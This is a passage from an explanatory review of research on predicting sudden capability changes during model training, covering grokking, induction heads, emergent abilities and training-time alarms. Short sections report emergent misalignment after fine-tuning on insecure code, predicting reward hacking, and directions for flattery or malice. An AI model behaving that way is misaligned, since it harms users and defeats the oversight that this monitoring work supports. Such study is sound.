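*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) independently followed the same precursor across 22 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models. The models abruptly began attending to the previous token between one and four billion tokens into training, and the change looked the same in both. The study had also registered an attempt to identify the future previous-token head from patterns in its weights before it formed. The attempt failed, and the right head ranked low on the chosen measure even while it was forming.

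In these models, the precursor is itself a sudden change, and the one registered attempt to predict it failed. The precursor can be used to predict induction, but for now only once it has appeared.

### How reliable the evidence is

Howe's alarm gave no false alarms in 33 negative runs, but an alarm with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would do the same about 18% of the time. At 95% confidence, the result is compatible with a rate as high as 8.7%, and ruling out a rate above 5% would have required 59 blocked runs without a false alarm. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat the same statistical problem in safety testing, where a developer wants to conclude from a limited number of trials that a model can't do something. They test against a threshold chosen beforehand. Howe's preprint calls the false-alarm rate "certified", which is too strong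 for 33 runs if the threshold is the 5% cap.

The calculation also assumes that future negative runs will resemble the 33. The second language Howe tried, which was designed to fool the original alarm, shows how much this assumption matters. More blocked runs in the first language would have made the alarm look safer, but it would still have failed ten times out of ten in the second.

Registering the rules in advance makes the successes more credible, but Howe used a personal repository rather than an independent registry. A public history of changes lets readers check the order in which rules and results appeared, but not whether an author tried something privately first. It also makes later changes to the rules visible without preventing them. *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026), for example, registered its hypotheses in the repository on an August evening,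 before any of its networks had finished training. Two more commits amended them the next morning, after data existed. The study also skipped some of its registered controls, and it describes itself as exploratory for these reasons.

There is no sign that Howe's frozen rules were similarly amended. Howe also reports many failures, including two tests that broke the preprint's main rule, which is evidence against selective reporting. But the same person designed the languages, chose how to block induction, wrote the alarms and scored them. Howe also acknowledges that the seeds used to calibrate the first language-model forecasts were not blind.

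Another reason to repeat the experiments elsewhere is that small numerical differences may affect whether a network groks. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) studied networks with about 12,000 weights. Changing the number of processor threads appeared to lower the share of runs that grokked from 95% to 55%, and moving to a graphics card appeared to lower it to 45%. The study concludes that theories of grokking should describe a distribution over many runs instead of one representative run. Howe's language models may be less sensitive, but they all ran on a single graphics card, so the experiments don't show whether the 84% figure would hold on other hardware.

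The preprint does not appear to have been peer reviewed, and no independent replication or detailed criticism seems to have been published. The positive result concerns one capability, in two-layer models trained on artificial languages. Repeating the experiment would be cheap because it used a consumer graphics card, the RTX 3080. The most informative replication would come from another team that wrote its own training code and designed its own blocked runs.

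## Sudden changes observed in language-model training

Howe could train the same small model dozens of times, but developers of large language models usually train each model once and save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Most evidence about sudden changes in these models comes from studying the checkpoints afterward.

Sudden changes in language-model training rarely meet the definition of grokking. During pretraining, the main phase in which a model learns to predict text, it usually sees each passage about once. It also never comes close to predicting its training text perfectly, because text isn't that predictable, so there is no clear point at which it has fitted its training data but not yet generalized. Still, some abilities appear abruptly, and in several cases something inside the model changed first.

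### The bump in the loss curve

The best-known case involves induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examined 34 transformers with up to 13 billion weights. It measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, by comparing a model's loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th.

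In models with more than one layer, the difference was below 0.15 nats early in training and about 0.4 nats after a short window between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Loss is measured in nats, and an improvement of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability. For the large models, this window ended within the first 1–2% of training. The loss curve also had a small bump during this window, the only place where improvement sped up instead of slowing down.

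Induction heads formed during the same period of training. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, a model became much better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The team had good evidence of a causal link in small models. Ordinary one-layer models, which can't form induction heads, didn't show the jump. When the team built the previous-token step into the attention calculation, as described earlier, the jump appeared in one-layer models and came earlier in two-layer ones. In small models that lacked the usual neuron layers, deleting the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. The team didn't report such deletions for the large models, where the jump and the formation of induction heads could have had a common cause, such as the model learning to combine its layers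 in many useful ways at once.

This study doesn't show that one change came before the other. The large models had only about 15 checkpoints, at steps that doubled each time. Most had checkpoints at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one fell inside the window. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) also found, in a small model on an artificial task, that the loss dropped as induction circuits formed. The earlier sign that Howe used, the previous-token head, requires measuring a different part of the circuit.

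### A formula based on the training settings

It may be possible to predict roughly when induction heads will form without looking inside the model. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, compared models with between 50 million and 7 billion weights. They found that the timing depended on the batch size B (the number of passages per step) and the context size C (the number of tokens per passage), but not significantly on model size. Their formula for the number of steps is

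steps ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62).

Larger batches need fewer steps but more text. With passages of 1,024 tokens, a batch of 16 gives about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens, while a batch of 512 gives about 780 steps, or 407 million tokens.

Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, and three seeds gave similar results in six representative settings. But the number of tokens per step ranged from about 500 to 2 million, and over such a wide range a formula can be off by a factor of two or more and still have a high correlation. Its predictions for three groups of models came out too early:

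| Models | Passages × tokens per step | Formula (billion tokens) | Observed (billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, measured by Howe | 1,024 × 2,048 | 0.8 | between 1.1 and 2.1 |
| Small models of Olsson and colleagues | 128 × 8,192 | 0.4 | between 1 and 3 |
| First-generation OLMo, measured by Howe | about 2,000 × 2,048 | 1.3 | between 8 and 12 |

Some of the difference comes from the definitions. The formula predicts when an attention score first bends, while Howe recorded when copying ability reached a fixed level. The learning rate may also matter, and the formula has no term for it. Olsson and colleagues were still raising the learning rate of their small models during the first 1.5 billion tokens, and a lower rate delayed induction in Howe's experiments. The formula is therefore most useful for models trained much like those used to fit it.

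The effect of context length on when induction heads form may differ between tasks. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that in a minimal artificial task, the time before induction heads formed grew with the square of the context length. On natural text, longer contexts made them form in fewer steps. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a longer context provides more tokens and more repetition per step but makes the relevant earlier token harder to find. The benefits seem to outweigh this difficulty on natural text.

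The text itself determines whether induction heads form. The team trained 60 models on text with controlled amounts of repetition. They varied how often a token had already appeared in the passage (frequency) and how often the same token followed it again (reliability). The boundary between success and failure was approximately

reliability = 0.156 · frequency^(−0.378).

For induction heads to form, the same continuation has to follow a repeated token about 20% of the time if half the tokens are repeats, and about 48% of the time if only 5% are. The total number of repeated pairs isn't enough to predict whether they will form. Induction heads formed when 10% of tokens were repeats and the same continuation followed 90% of the time, but not when 90% were repeats and it followed 10% of the time, although both give the same number of repeated pairs. A developer could use statistics of the training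 text to estimate whether induction heads will form.

The experiments also show how a coarse test can make a mechanism appear to form before the ability. Copying accuracy rose slightly later than the attention score, but the average rank of the correct token improved at about the same time as the score. Accuracy counts only the model's first choice, so the correct token can climb from last place among 50,257 candidates to second without changing accuracy. A finer test of the outputs would have removed most of the attention score's lead.

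### Grammar in BERT

There is better evidence for grammar that an internal structure came first. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT-Base, which has about 110 million weights and learns by filling in hidden words. In all three seeds, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. At the start of this drop, some attention heads abruptly began to focus on grammatically related words, for example linking "nests" to "ugly" and "builds". The model improved sharply only later in the drop on a grammar test that requires preferring the correct sentence in each pair.

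The researchers worked out this order after training. They dated each change by its sharpest upward bend, which requires measurements from before and after the bend. With the 5,000-step spacing they give as an example, an observer would have to wait 5,000 steps after the first bend to identify it. The whole drop lasted only about 10,000 steps, so the observer would have little warning.

To test whether grammar depends on the attention structure, the team added a term to the loss that penalized or rewarded attention between grammatically related words.

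| Attention to related words | Loss at step 100,000 | Grammar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

When the penalty was applied throughout training, the sharp improvement in grammar didn't occur. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for complex grammar. The experiment is much better evidence than the order of events alone, but the penalty may also have harmed grammar directly by making the relevant words harder to use. The penalized models still scored well above the 50% expected from guessing, and the researchers acknowledge that models eventually develop other ways to represent some of these abilities.

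Rewarding structure left the grammar score unchanged, and the amount of structure did not correlate with grammatical ability across ordinary training runs with different random seeds. The appearance of structure could therefore indicate that grammar is about to improve, but not how good it will become.

Sudden drops in loss would have been a misleading alarm for grammar learning, because penalized models had a sharp drop at around step 6,000 with no clear jump in grammar afterward. The team attributes this drop to a competing strategy. When the researchers removed the penalty well before the drop, the grammatical structure could still form abruptly, but when they waited until after it, the structure no longer appeared in the same way. Removing the penalty during the drop produced the worst models, so an alarm that prompts developers to change the training at such a moment could do harm.

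### Stages found without knowing the mechanism

Researchers can look for induction heads or grammatical attention only if they already know about them. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used a more general quantity, the local learning coefficient, which describes how freely the weights can change without noticeably raising the loss.

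The local learning coefficient, λ, describes how much room there is to change a network's weights without raising the loss much. For small ε, the volume of weight settings near the current one whose loss is at most ε higher is roughly proportional to ε^λ. If there is a single weight w and the loss is w², then w can range from −√ε to √ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the bottom of the curve is flatter and λ is only 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first range by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 10. A low coefficient therefore means that many small changes to the weights leave the network's performance intact, which is one sense in which the network is simple.

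The volume cannot be measured directly in a large network, so the team started from a checkpoint, used a noisy form of training to move the weights around near it, and recorded how much the loss rose on average. They repeated this throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights, and treated the flat points in the resulting curve as boundaries between stages.

| Training steps | Main change in the model |
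|---|---|
| 0–900 | learns which token commonly follows another |
| 900–6,500 | learns common longer phrases and uses word position |
| 6,500–8,500 | previous-token heads begin to form |
| 8,500–17,000 | induction heads form and in-context learning appears |
| after 17,000 | no major change found |

Most of the boundaries coincided with changes that the team could identify by other means, and runs with other seeds went through similar stages. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) still lists the main changes in the last stage as undetermined. A flat point in the curve may thus mark the end of one stage without showing what will change in the next, or whether the next stage will matter. The researchers also located these points after smoothing the recorded curve, which is easier than recognizing a brief plateau during training.

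A different measurement gave the earliest sign of induction. Between steps 900 and 6,500, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to pass information to each other through shared internal directions. This was at least 2,000 steps before the induction heads began to form, and neither the model's outputs nor its attention patterns had measurably changed. But the team knew which heads to examine because they had already seen the finished circuit.

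The coefficient may be most useful for detecting changes that nobody is testing for. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a model with about 50,000 weights to infer a linear rule from examples. From step 40,000 to step 320,000, the model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. The coefficient fell markedly over this period, while a test on typical inputs would have shown only the improvement. The researchers have not shown that changes in the coefficient cause changes in behavior, and they expect it to reveal only large changes.

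### Delayed generalization on text seen once

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking itself in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights. The model trained on most of its text about once, so it couldn't memorize a fixed set of examples through repetition. They counted a passage as memorized once the model's loss on it was low and stayed close to its final value. A passage can meet this condition before the model has trained on it, if training on similar text has already made it easy to predict.

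Generalization can be delayed under this definition because the loss stops falling at different times for different text. The loss on one group of math passages may stop falling early, while training on other text keeps changing weights that the model also uses for math. These changes can later improve its answers to math questions without further lowering the loss on those passages.

The researchers matched groups of training passages to similar test questions and found delays of this kind. Groups whose loss settled later tended to have longer delays. The researchers call the effect local grokking because each group has its own timing.

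OLMoE's late success on the test is grokking in a much looser sense than in modular addition. A network learning modular addition trains on the same examples throughout, so its late success has to come from changes in how it handles them. OLMoE kept receiving new text, which may have taught it what it needed for the test.

The team grouped questions by the checkpoint from which the model consistently answered them correctly, which also makes the improvement look more sudden. The model must have answered every question in a group incorrectly at the previous checkpoint, so the group's accuracy has to jump. Accuracy on whole benchmarks doesn't have this problem, and it also improved steadily only after the model had memorized many passages. That is weaker evidence of grokking, since accuracy and memorization would both tend to rise as training continues.

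Li and colleagues then looked for an internal signal. In each layer, OLMoE uses only a few of many subnetworks, called experts, for each token. After the loss on a group of passages had settled, the selection of experts became more similar from passage to passage and more consistent from layer to layer. The correlations of these two measures with test accuracy ranged from 0.92 to 0.99 in absolute value, while training and validation loss correlated with it more weakly and less consistently.

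The team calculated these correlations only from checkpoints after accuracy had begun its sustained rise, so they don't show that the measures give advance warning. The team also seems to have used very few checkpoints. A rank correlation from a few points can take only certain values, and the 0.9487 reported for math is what four checkpoints with one tie would give. The values for the other subjects are consistent with four to six checkpoints. Over so few points, almost anything that changes steadily during training, including the step count, will correlate strongly with rising accuracy. The measures could still be an easy way to monitor progress, since they need no test questions.

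### Emergent misalignment during fine-tuning

Sudden changes can also occur during fine-tuning, a shorter phase that adapts an already trained model. In emergent misalignment, a model becomes broadly harmful after training on a narrow task. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) reports that experiments in 2025 found an abrupt internal change in models of several families and sizes. The experiments used rank-1 LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a very small addition to them. Each addition can push the model's internal state in only one direction, which makes it easier to follow. The directions that produced misalignment formed within a narrow window of training steps.

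The paper also describes work by Arnold and Lörch (2025), who found that the gradient norm, the overall size of the slope that drives the weight updates, peaked substantially before the behavior changed. They treat this internal change as an early warning.

A long enough delay would leave time to stop the run, but false alarms are a serious concern. A large gradient means that small changes to the weights can strongly affect the loss, and this could also happen when a model learns a harmless new style or format. To find out how often false alarms occur, researchers would have to measure the gradient in many fine-tuning runs that don't lead to misalignment.

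*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* reports that misaligned models end up with similar internal directions for misalignment even when their training differs. This finding may be more promising for forecasts, because researchers might be able to identify the direction in one finished model and watch for it in the next run. They couldn't do this with the key frequencies of modular addition, which changed from seed to seed.

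The paper also proposes that the delay after the gradient peak follows a law developed by Truong and colleagues, but it does not rigorously prove this for fine-tuning. Their delay law for grokking could not predict which of ten runs with the same settings would have longer delays, so the proposal needs to be tested separately.

### What single runs leave open

In all five pretraining studies in this table, researchers established the order of events after training.

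| Study | Largest model (weights) | What jumped | What moved first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | 13 billion | in-context learning | no clear order |
| Aoyama and colleagues | 7 billion | induction heads | attention score, slightly before copying accuracy |
| Chen and colleagues | 110 million | grammar | attention to related words |
| Hoogland and colleagues | 3 million | in-context learning | information passing between heads |
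| Li and colleagues | 7 billion | answers to groups of questions | loss on similar training text |

If an internal measure rises after a billion tokens in one training run and an ability appears after two billion, that run alone can't show whether the next will have the same billion-token delay, the same two-to-one ratio, or no relation between the measure and the ability. Howe had to compare 80 runs to find that the ratio was more stable than the delay.

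Studying many different models once each doesn't fully solve this problem. Olsson and colleagues trained each of their 34 models once, and models that shared a dataset saw the same examples in the same order. Some of the agreement in timing could therefore come from the data, although small models trained on a second dataset changed in the same way. Howe found that five sets of Pythia checkpoints all acquired induction at about 2.1 billion tokens, but they shared a batch size and context size. Agreement between them doesn't show whether a signal could predict which runs would change early and which late.

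Such studies also provide few negative runs. Every model with more than one layer that Olsson and colleagues examined developed induction heads.

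## How far the inference to large models holds

Researchers who study grokking in small networks usually hope to learn something about large ones. They reason roughly that some small networks improve abruptly after a long period of hidden progress, and large language models also change abruptly, so large models may have internal signs of progress that someone could measure before the changes happen.

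The analogy with grokking supports only the claim that abrupt changes in large models may have forerunners. Induction heads are one ability of language models with a known forerunner, so the conclusion holds in at least one case. Whether it holds more widely depends on whether the abrupt changes in large models are real and happen in a similar way.

### Reasons to expect surprises

Steinhardt's 2022 post belongs to a series called *More Is Different for AI*, named after a 1972 essay in which the physicist Philip Anderson argued that more of the same thing can behave in a new way. A little uranium does nothing special, but enough of it packed densely starts a nuclear reaction. A highway that carries 10,000 cars in 15 minutes might need over an hour to carry 20,000.

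Steinhardt finds four such changes in AI. Around 1995, cheap storage made it practical to learn from data, and around 2015, faster hardware made deep networks practical. Around 2020, GPT-3 could pick up tasks from a few examples in its prompt, and its score on one translation test rose from 5 to 25 between versions with 100 million and 400 million weights. The fourth change, around 2021, is grokking. From these dates, he infers that such breaks are becoming more common, so anyone who predicts by extending trends should expect the trends to break.

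Four hand-picked dates are weak evidence for an accelerating pattern, and Steinhardt concedes that selection and recency probably affect his list. His argument is a fair reason to expect surprises, but it gives little reason to expect early signs of them inside a model. Cheap storage changed what researchers could build, and they could not have predicted that by measuring a model's internals. The uranium example is more encouraging. A sharp change can be predictable if someone understands its cause, as physicists do when they calculate how much uranium a chain reaction needs.

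### What carries over from grokking

Nanda and colleagues attribute grokking to a combination of a capability that forms rapidly, a limited training set and a rule such as weight decay that favors simple solutions. They isolated the effect of limited data in two further tasks. One network had to continue a repeated stretch within a random sequence, and the other had to pick out the only number above 9 in a sequence. As with sparse parity, both networks grokked only when they had to reuse a limited set of examples, which was 512 in these tasks. With new examples at every step, training and test loss both fell sharply, but at the same time.

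Pretraining on text that a model sees about once is closer to the version with new examples. The rapid formation of a capability therefore carries over without the long overlap with memorized answers. Because pretraining has few memorized answers to mask a working circuit, lead times may be shorter than in grokking experiments. Barez and colleagues also point to differences in dataset size and weight decay, and say studies have not shown that the quantitative results transfer to large-scale pretraining.

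A better reason to expect rapid formation in models of any size is that many circuits consist of parts that are useless alone. In Nanda and colleagues' random sequences, neighboring symbols are unrelated, so a previous-token head can't lower the loss until a second head uses its output, and the second head doesn't work without the first. The network still learns both. Nanda and colleagues favor the explanation that the starting weights already contain faint versions of many circuits. A faint version helps slightly, so training strengthens it, and its growth then accelerates as in modular addition. If they are right, a forerunner of the circuit exists for most of the wait but is very weak for much of it.

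A model's overall loss can fall smoothly even if the model gains individual abilities abruptly. Suppose it acquires 1,000 abilities, each abruptly, at times spread evenly over a million training steps. Its average loss then falls by a small amount every 1,000 steps and looks smooth on a graph. Barez and colleagues describe a theory of this kind, proposed by Michaud and colleagues in 2023. They also describe the opposite pattern, in which many attention heads develop induction-like behavior gradually and only their combined effect is sharp, so a researcher tracking a single head would see no jump to predict.

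### Jumps over time and jumps across size

Grokking happens during a single training run, whereas many of the abrupt changes reported in large models appear when models of different sizes are compared. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The evidence is a graph with one point for each finished model. No training run connects one point to the next, so researchers can't track a progress measure between them.

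Pretraining loss partly links jumps across model sizes to jumps during training. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tested saved copies of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights. Models of different sizes did about equally well on a task when their pretraining loss was the same. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a definition built on this idea, under which an ability is emergent if it is missing at higher pretraining loss and present at lower loss. Under this definition, a large model gains the ability when its loss falls below a threshold during training, while a small model whose loss stays above that threshold never gains it. The jump across sizes is then also a jump over time in the larger model's training run, where someone could observe it.

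The link concerns what models can do, and equal scores don't imply equally developed circuits. Snell and colleagues warn that it may not hold for models with a different design or training method. Even where it holds, an internal signal can appear only after the large model's training has begun, so a developer who wants to predict an ability before paying for that training has to work from smaller models that still lack it.

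### Sharp scores from smooth improvement

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many emergent abilities are a mirage created by the choice of score. In one of their examples, which Boaz Barak reproduces in his essay on Windows on Theory, models add two four-digit numbers. Performance jumps as the models grow if only a completely correct answer counts, but improves gradually if it is scored by the number of edits needed to correct the answer.

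If a model gets each symbol right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all L symbols of an answer right with probability p^L.

| Chance of each symbol being right | Whole answer right, 5 symbols | Whole answer right, 20 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

A steady improvement in the first column makes the last column stay flat for a long time and then rise steeply, without any sudden change inside the model.

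Barak accepts the examples but denies that all emergence is a mirage. Real tasks often require every step in a chain to be right, and a program that almost works may be useless. In his view, the jump in usefulness is therefore real even if its cause is gradual, and the score that rises steeply can be the one that matters. He adds that even a perfect forecast of a model's loss may not be enough to predict which tasks it will solve that a model trained with a tenth of the computation cannot.

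Other critics dispute that smooth scores remove the jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that some of those scores can improve when a model has learned nothing relevant. One is the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities a model gives to the options. On a four-option test where each option is correct equally often, a model that always gives the first option 70% and the others 10% each has an average error of 1.02. A model that always gives every option 25% has a better score, 0.75, although it doesn't use the question either. Snell and colleagues used the probability of the correct answer as a continuous score on two standard tests and still found a threshold. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of score explains only some reported jumps, and that it is still unclear which jumps reflect a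 change in the mechanism.

The objection has less force against grokking, because test loss also falls sharply when a network groks, even though it is a continuous score that reflects small improvements in probability. Still, restricted loss and the weights in sparse parity are alternative measurements that show gradual change instead of a jump, just as edit distance does for addition. Anyone can compute edit distance from a model's answers, but finding the gradual measures of grokking required looking inside the network and working out what it was computing.

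If a smooth score exists for an ability, a forecaster can extend the score's trend without analyzing circuits. Two groups have tried to forecast across scale in roughly this way.

### Forecasts from fine-tuned small models

Snell and colleagues try to predict when an ability will appear, using only models that still perform at about the level of guessing. They found that fine-tuning a model on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that more fine-tuning examples shift the threshold further. They describe performance as

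performance = A · max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the level of guessing, E is the loss at which improvement starts, and A is the rate of improvement below it. With B = 25%, E = 2.0 and a gain of 100 points per nat, a model with a loss of 2.1 scores 25% and one with a loss of 1.9 scores 35%. (These values are invented.) The threshold then depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D, as

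E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C.

The team fits these constants to many fine-tuned copies of small models. To predict the threshold for a model without fine-tuning, they set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt.

They fitted the formula to checkpoints of the 3-billion-weight OpenLLaMA model and checked it against the two larger models. On all four tests, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the actual one. They then withheld the later checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, it worked with 4.3 times less computation than it took to train the first model with the ability. The factor was 3.9 for grade-school math problems, 2.3 for judging whether sentences are grammatical and 1.9 for commonsense questions. On the math problems, one prediction between two successful ones narrowly failed.

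A harder case used LLaMA 2, Meta's family of models with up to 70 billion weights. The largest solved 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming test. The formula put the threshold 0.15 nats below that model's loss. The team estimated that a model would need about 325 billion weights to reach it, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, but they had no such model to test. If a drop of 0.15 nats requires a model 4.6 times as large, a drop of 0.1 nats requires one two or three times as large, so a tolerance of 0.1 nats can be lenient. Loss falls faster with size among small models, so the tolerance was probably stricter on the four main tests, but the shortest forecasts should still be compared with a simple guess that the ability is about to appear.

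Nobody knows why the method works. Fine-tuning may speed up a change already under way inside the model, or it may bring out an ability the model already had. In the first case, the amount of fine-tuning needed would be a kind of progress measure that doesn't require finding the circuit.

### Forecasts from very rare successes

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, start from the idea that small models seem to lack an ability because ordinary tests are too coarse to detect rare successes. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions. The team therefore has a model answer the same question repeatedly until it succeeds once or twice, with a limit of about 100,000 attempts. They estimate its success rate by dividing successes by attempts.

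Measured this way, success rates on several tasks followed

success rate = exp(−c · N^(−α)),

where N is the number of weights and c and α are constants for the task. The formula also bears on Barak's point about chains of steps. If each of L steps follows it with the same constants, the whole chain has the same formula with L · c in place of c. Such a task looks abrupt on an ordinary graph and is still predictable, provided researchers can measure very small success rates and recognize a success automatically.

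The team fitted models with 30 million to 1.5 billion weights and predicted the results of one with 2.4 billion.

| Task | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code, first series of models | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| Writing code, second series | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% |
| Understanding dates | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Guessing films from emojis | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

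The 0.05% error that the paper highlights is the smallest of the four. The largest is on the emoji task, a standard example of an emergent ability. The forecasts also extend only to a model that is not much larger, with 1.6 times as many weights. Because the team kept the ratio of text to weights fixed, that model needed about 2.6 times the computation.

On five of eight tasks that required models to pick up unusual patterns from examples, success grew increasingly faster than the formula predicted, which Hu and colleagues call accelerated emergence. They prove that chains of steps can't cause it if each step follows the formula, because the hardest step eventually slows the whole chain down. They propose instead that a model contains several circuits for a task and does about as well as the best of them, an idea borrowed from Varma and colleagues' account of grokking.

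Two invented circuits show why this is a problem for forecasts. With N in billions of weights, circuit 1 succeeds at a rate of exp(−6 · N^(−0.1)) and circuit 2 at a rate of exp(−12 · N^(−0.5)). At 1 billion weights, circuit 1 succeeds 0.25% of the time and circuit 2 0.0006%, so nearly all successes come from circuit 1. A forecast based on those successes gives a rate of 2.3% at 100 billion weights. The actual rate there is 30%, because circuit 2 overtakes circuit 1 at about 5.7 billion.

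In this example, measuring circuit 2 directly would give a warning that the scores of small models don't provide. This is perhaps the best argument for using internal measures on large models, but the evidence that real models work this way is weak. The team fitted a two-circuit curve to data it had already collected, from 20 questions per task, and a curve with more adjustable constants will usually fit better. It did not look for the circuits, and it says it has not predicted these tasks in advance.

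Forecasting within a run and forecasting across scale have different requirements, so they could complement each other.

| | Howe's precursor alarm | Snell and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | step at which an ability appears | loss at which it appears | success rate of a larger model |
| Needs a known circuit | yes | no | no |
| Needs a test for the ability | yes | yes | yes |
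| Largest model in a checked forecast | two layers | 13 billion weights | 2.4 billion weights |
| How far ahead | last sixth of the wait | 1.9 to 4.3 times the computation | about 2.6 times the computation |

OpenAI has reported forecasts across much larger differences in training computation. According to Snell and colleagues, it predicted some GPT-4 scores from models trained with 1,000 times less computation, but those smaller models already had the tested abilities to some degree. Hu and colleagues note that OpenAI did not disclose its method and that it acknowledged it could not predict some abilities.

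More recent results mostly concern other kinds of forecast. Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 method that uses a small sample of queries to estimate how often a deployed model will behave harmfully across up to 1,000 times as many. That model has already finished training. A 2026 study comes closer to forecasting changes during training, using signals such as the diversity of a model's outputs to predict later reward hacking. Given one case that led to reward hacking and one that did not, its method would rank them correctly 82% of the time. That is well above chance, but it doesn't measure how many cases the method would catch with few false alarms.

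### Watching a large model during training

Nanda and colleagues describe three ways their approach might work on large models. If researchers learn to explain most of what a large model does, they can analyze it as the group analyzed modular addition and use parts of the mechanism as progress measures. The group was unsure whether this will ever be possible, or whether every behavior has an explanation people can understand. If researchers can explain only fragments, they can use small models as a guide to what to measure, as happened with induction heads. If they can explain nothing, they may still find measures that need no explanation, either through automated analysis or by testing general measures on many small networks.

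The tests described so far support the middle route, which Howe used to forecast induction, more than they support general measures such as weight norm and the commutator defect.

Even the middle route requires someone to name the capability beforehand. Forecasting across scale has the same weakness, since Snell and colleagues' fine-tuning method requires examples of the task and Hu and colleagues' method requires a way to recognize success. Using the fine-tuning method to forecast a dangerous capability would also mean training a model to have it.

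Researchers must also know the circuit. Howe points out that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor. An ability is hardest to forecast in the first model to acquire it, because nobody has studied its circuit yet. Fine-tuned small models might get around this, because they show the ability early and researchers could search them for the circuit. That would work only if fine-tuning builds the same circuit as ordinary training, which is part of what Snell and colleagues could not explain.

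Negative runs are scarce because a developer usually trains its largest model once. Howe considers a library of blocked runs the most practical lesson for developers from the study. One project suggests that this is feasible at a moderate size for some capabilities. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers filtered text related to biological hazards out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights, and the models did not acquire the targeted knowledge. The researchers aimed to make models safer, but such a model could also serve as a negative run for an alarm on that knowledge. It is much less clear what text one would remove to block a general ability such as planning or deception.

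How many false alarms a developer can tolerate depends on what happens after an alarm. In a 2023 study on predicting which passages a model will memorize, Biderman and colleagues argued that misses matter more than false alarms, because a miss means training a full model that leaks private text, while a false alarm wastes only a trial run that takes little compute. False alarms matter more when an alarm halts a large run partway through.

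The training recipe must also stay similar enough for old calibrations to apply. In Howe's grokking experiments with handwritten digits, some changes in training made the weight-norm alarm fail. An alarm that combined an internal signal with a range of workable weight norms, taken from earlier experiments, still gave 12,400 steps of warning, so knowledge of the mechanism made the alarm more robust. But developers tend to change data, design and learning rate between generations of models, so they would have to recalibrate often. Howe's method recalibrates by training many copies of a model that differ only in their seeds. That would be too expensive for the largest models, so a developer would have to calibrate on small models and trust that the multiplier stays the same as models grow, which nobody has tested at such a scale.

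Barez and colleagues say a working system would measure a chosen quantity at each checkpoint, compare it with limits fixed in advance, change the training if the quantity crosses them, and test the model again afterward. They report that no published system does all of this at scale, though separate studies have demonstrated individual steps. In their closest example, researchers identified internal directions that correspond to traits such as flattery or malice. A model's movement along such a direction during fine-tuning correlated strongly with changes in its behavior, and pushing the model along the same direction during training limited how much of the trait it acquired. Researchers using this method must describe the trait in ordinary language, but they don't have to work out a circuit by hand.
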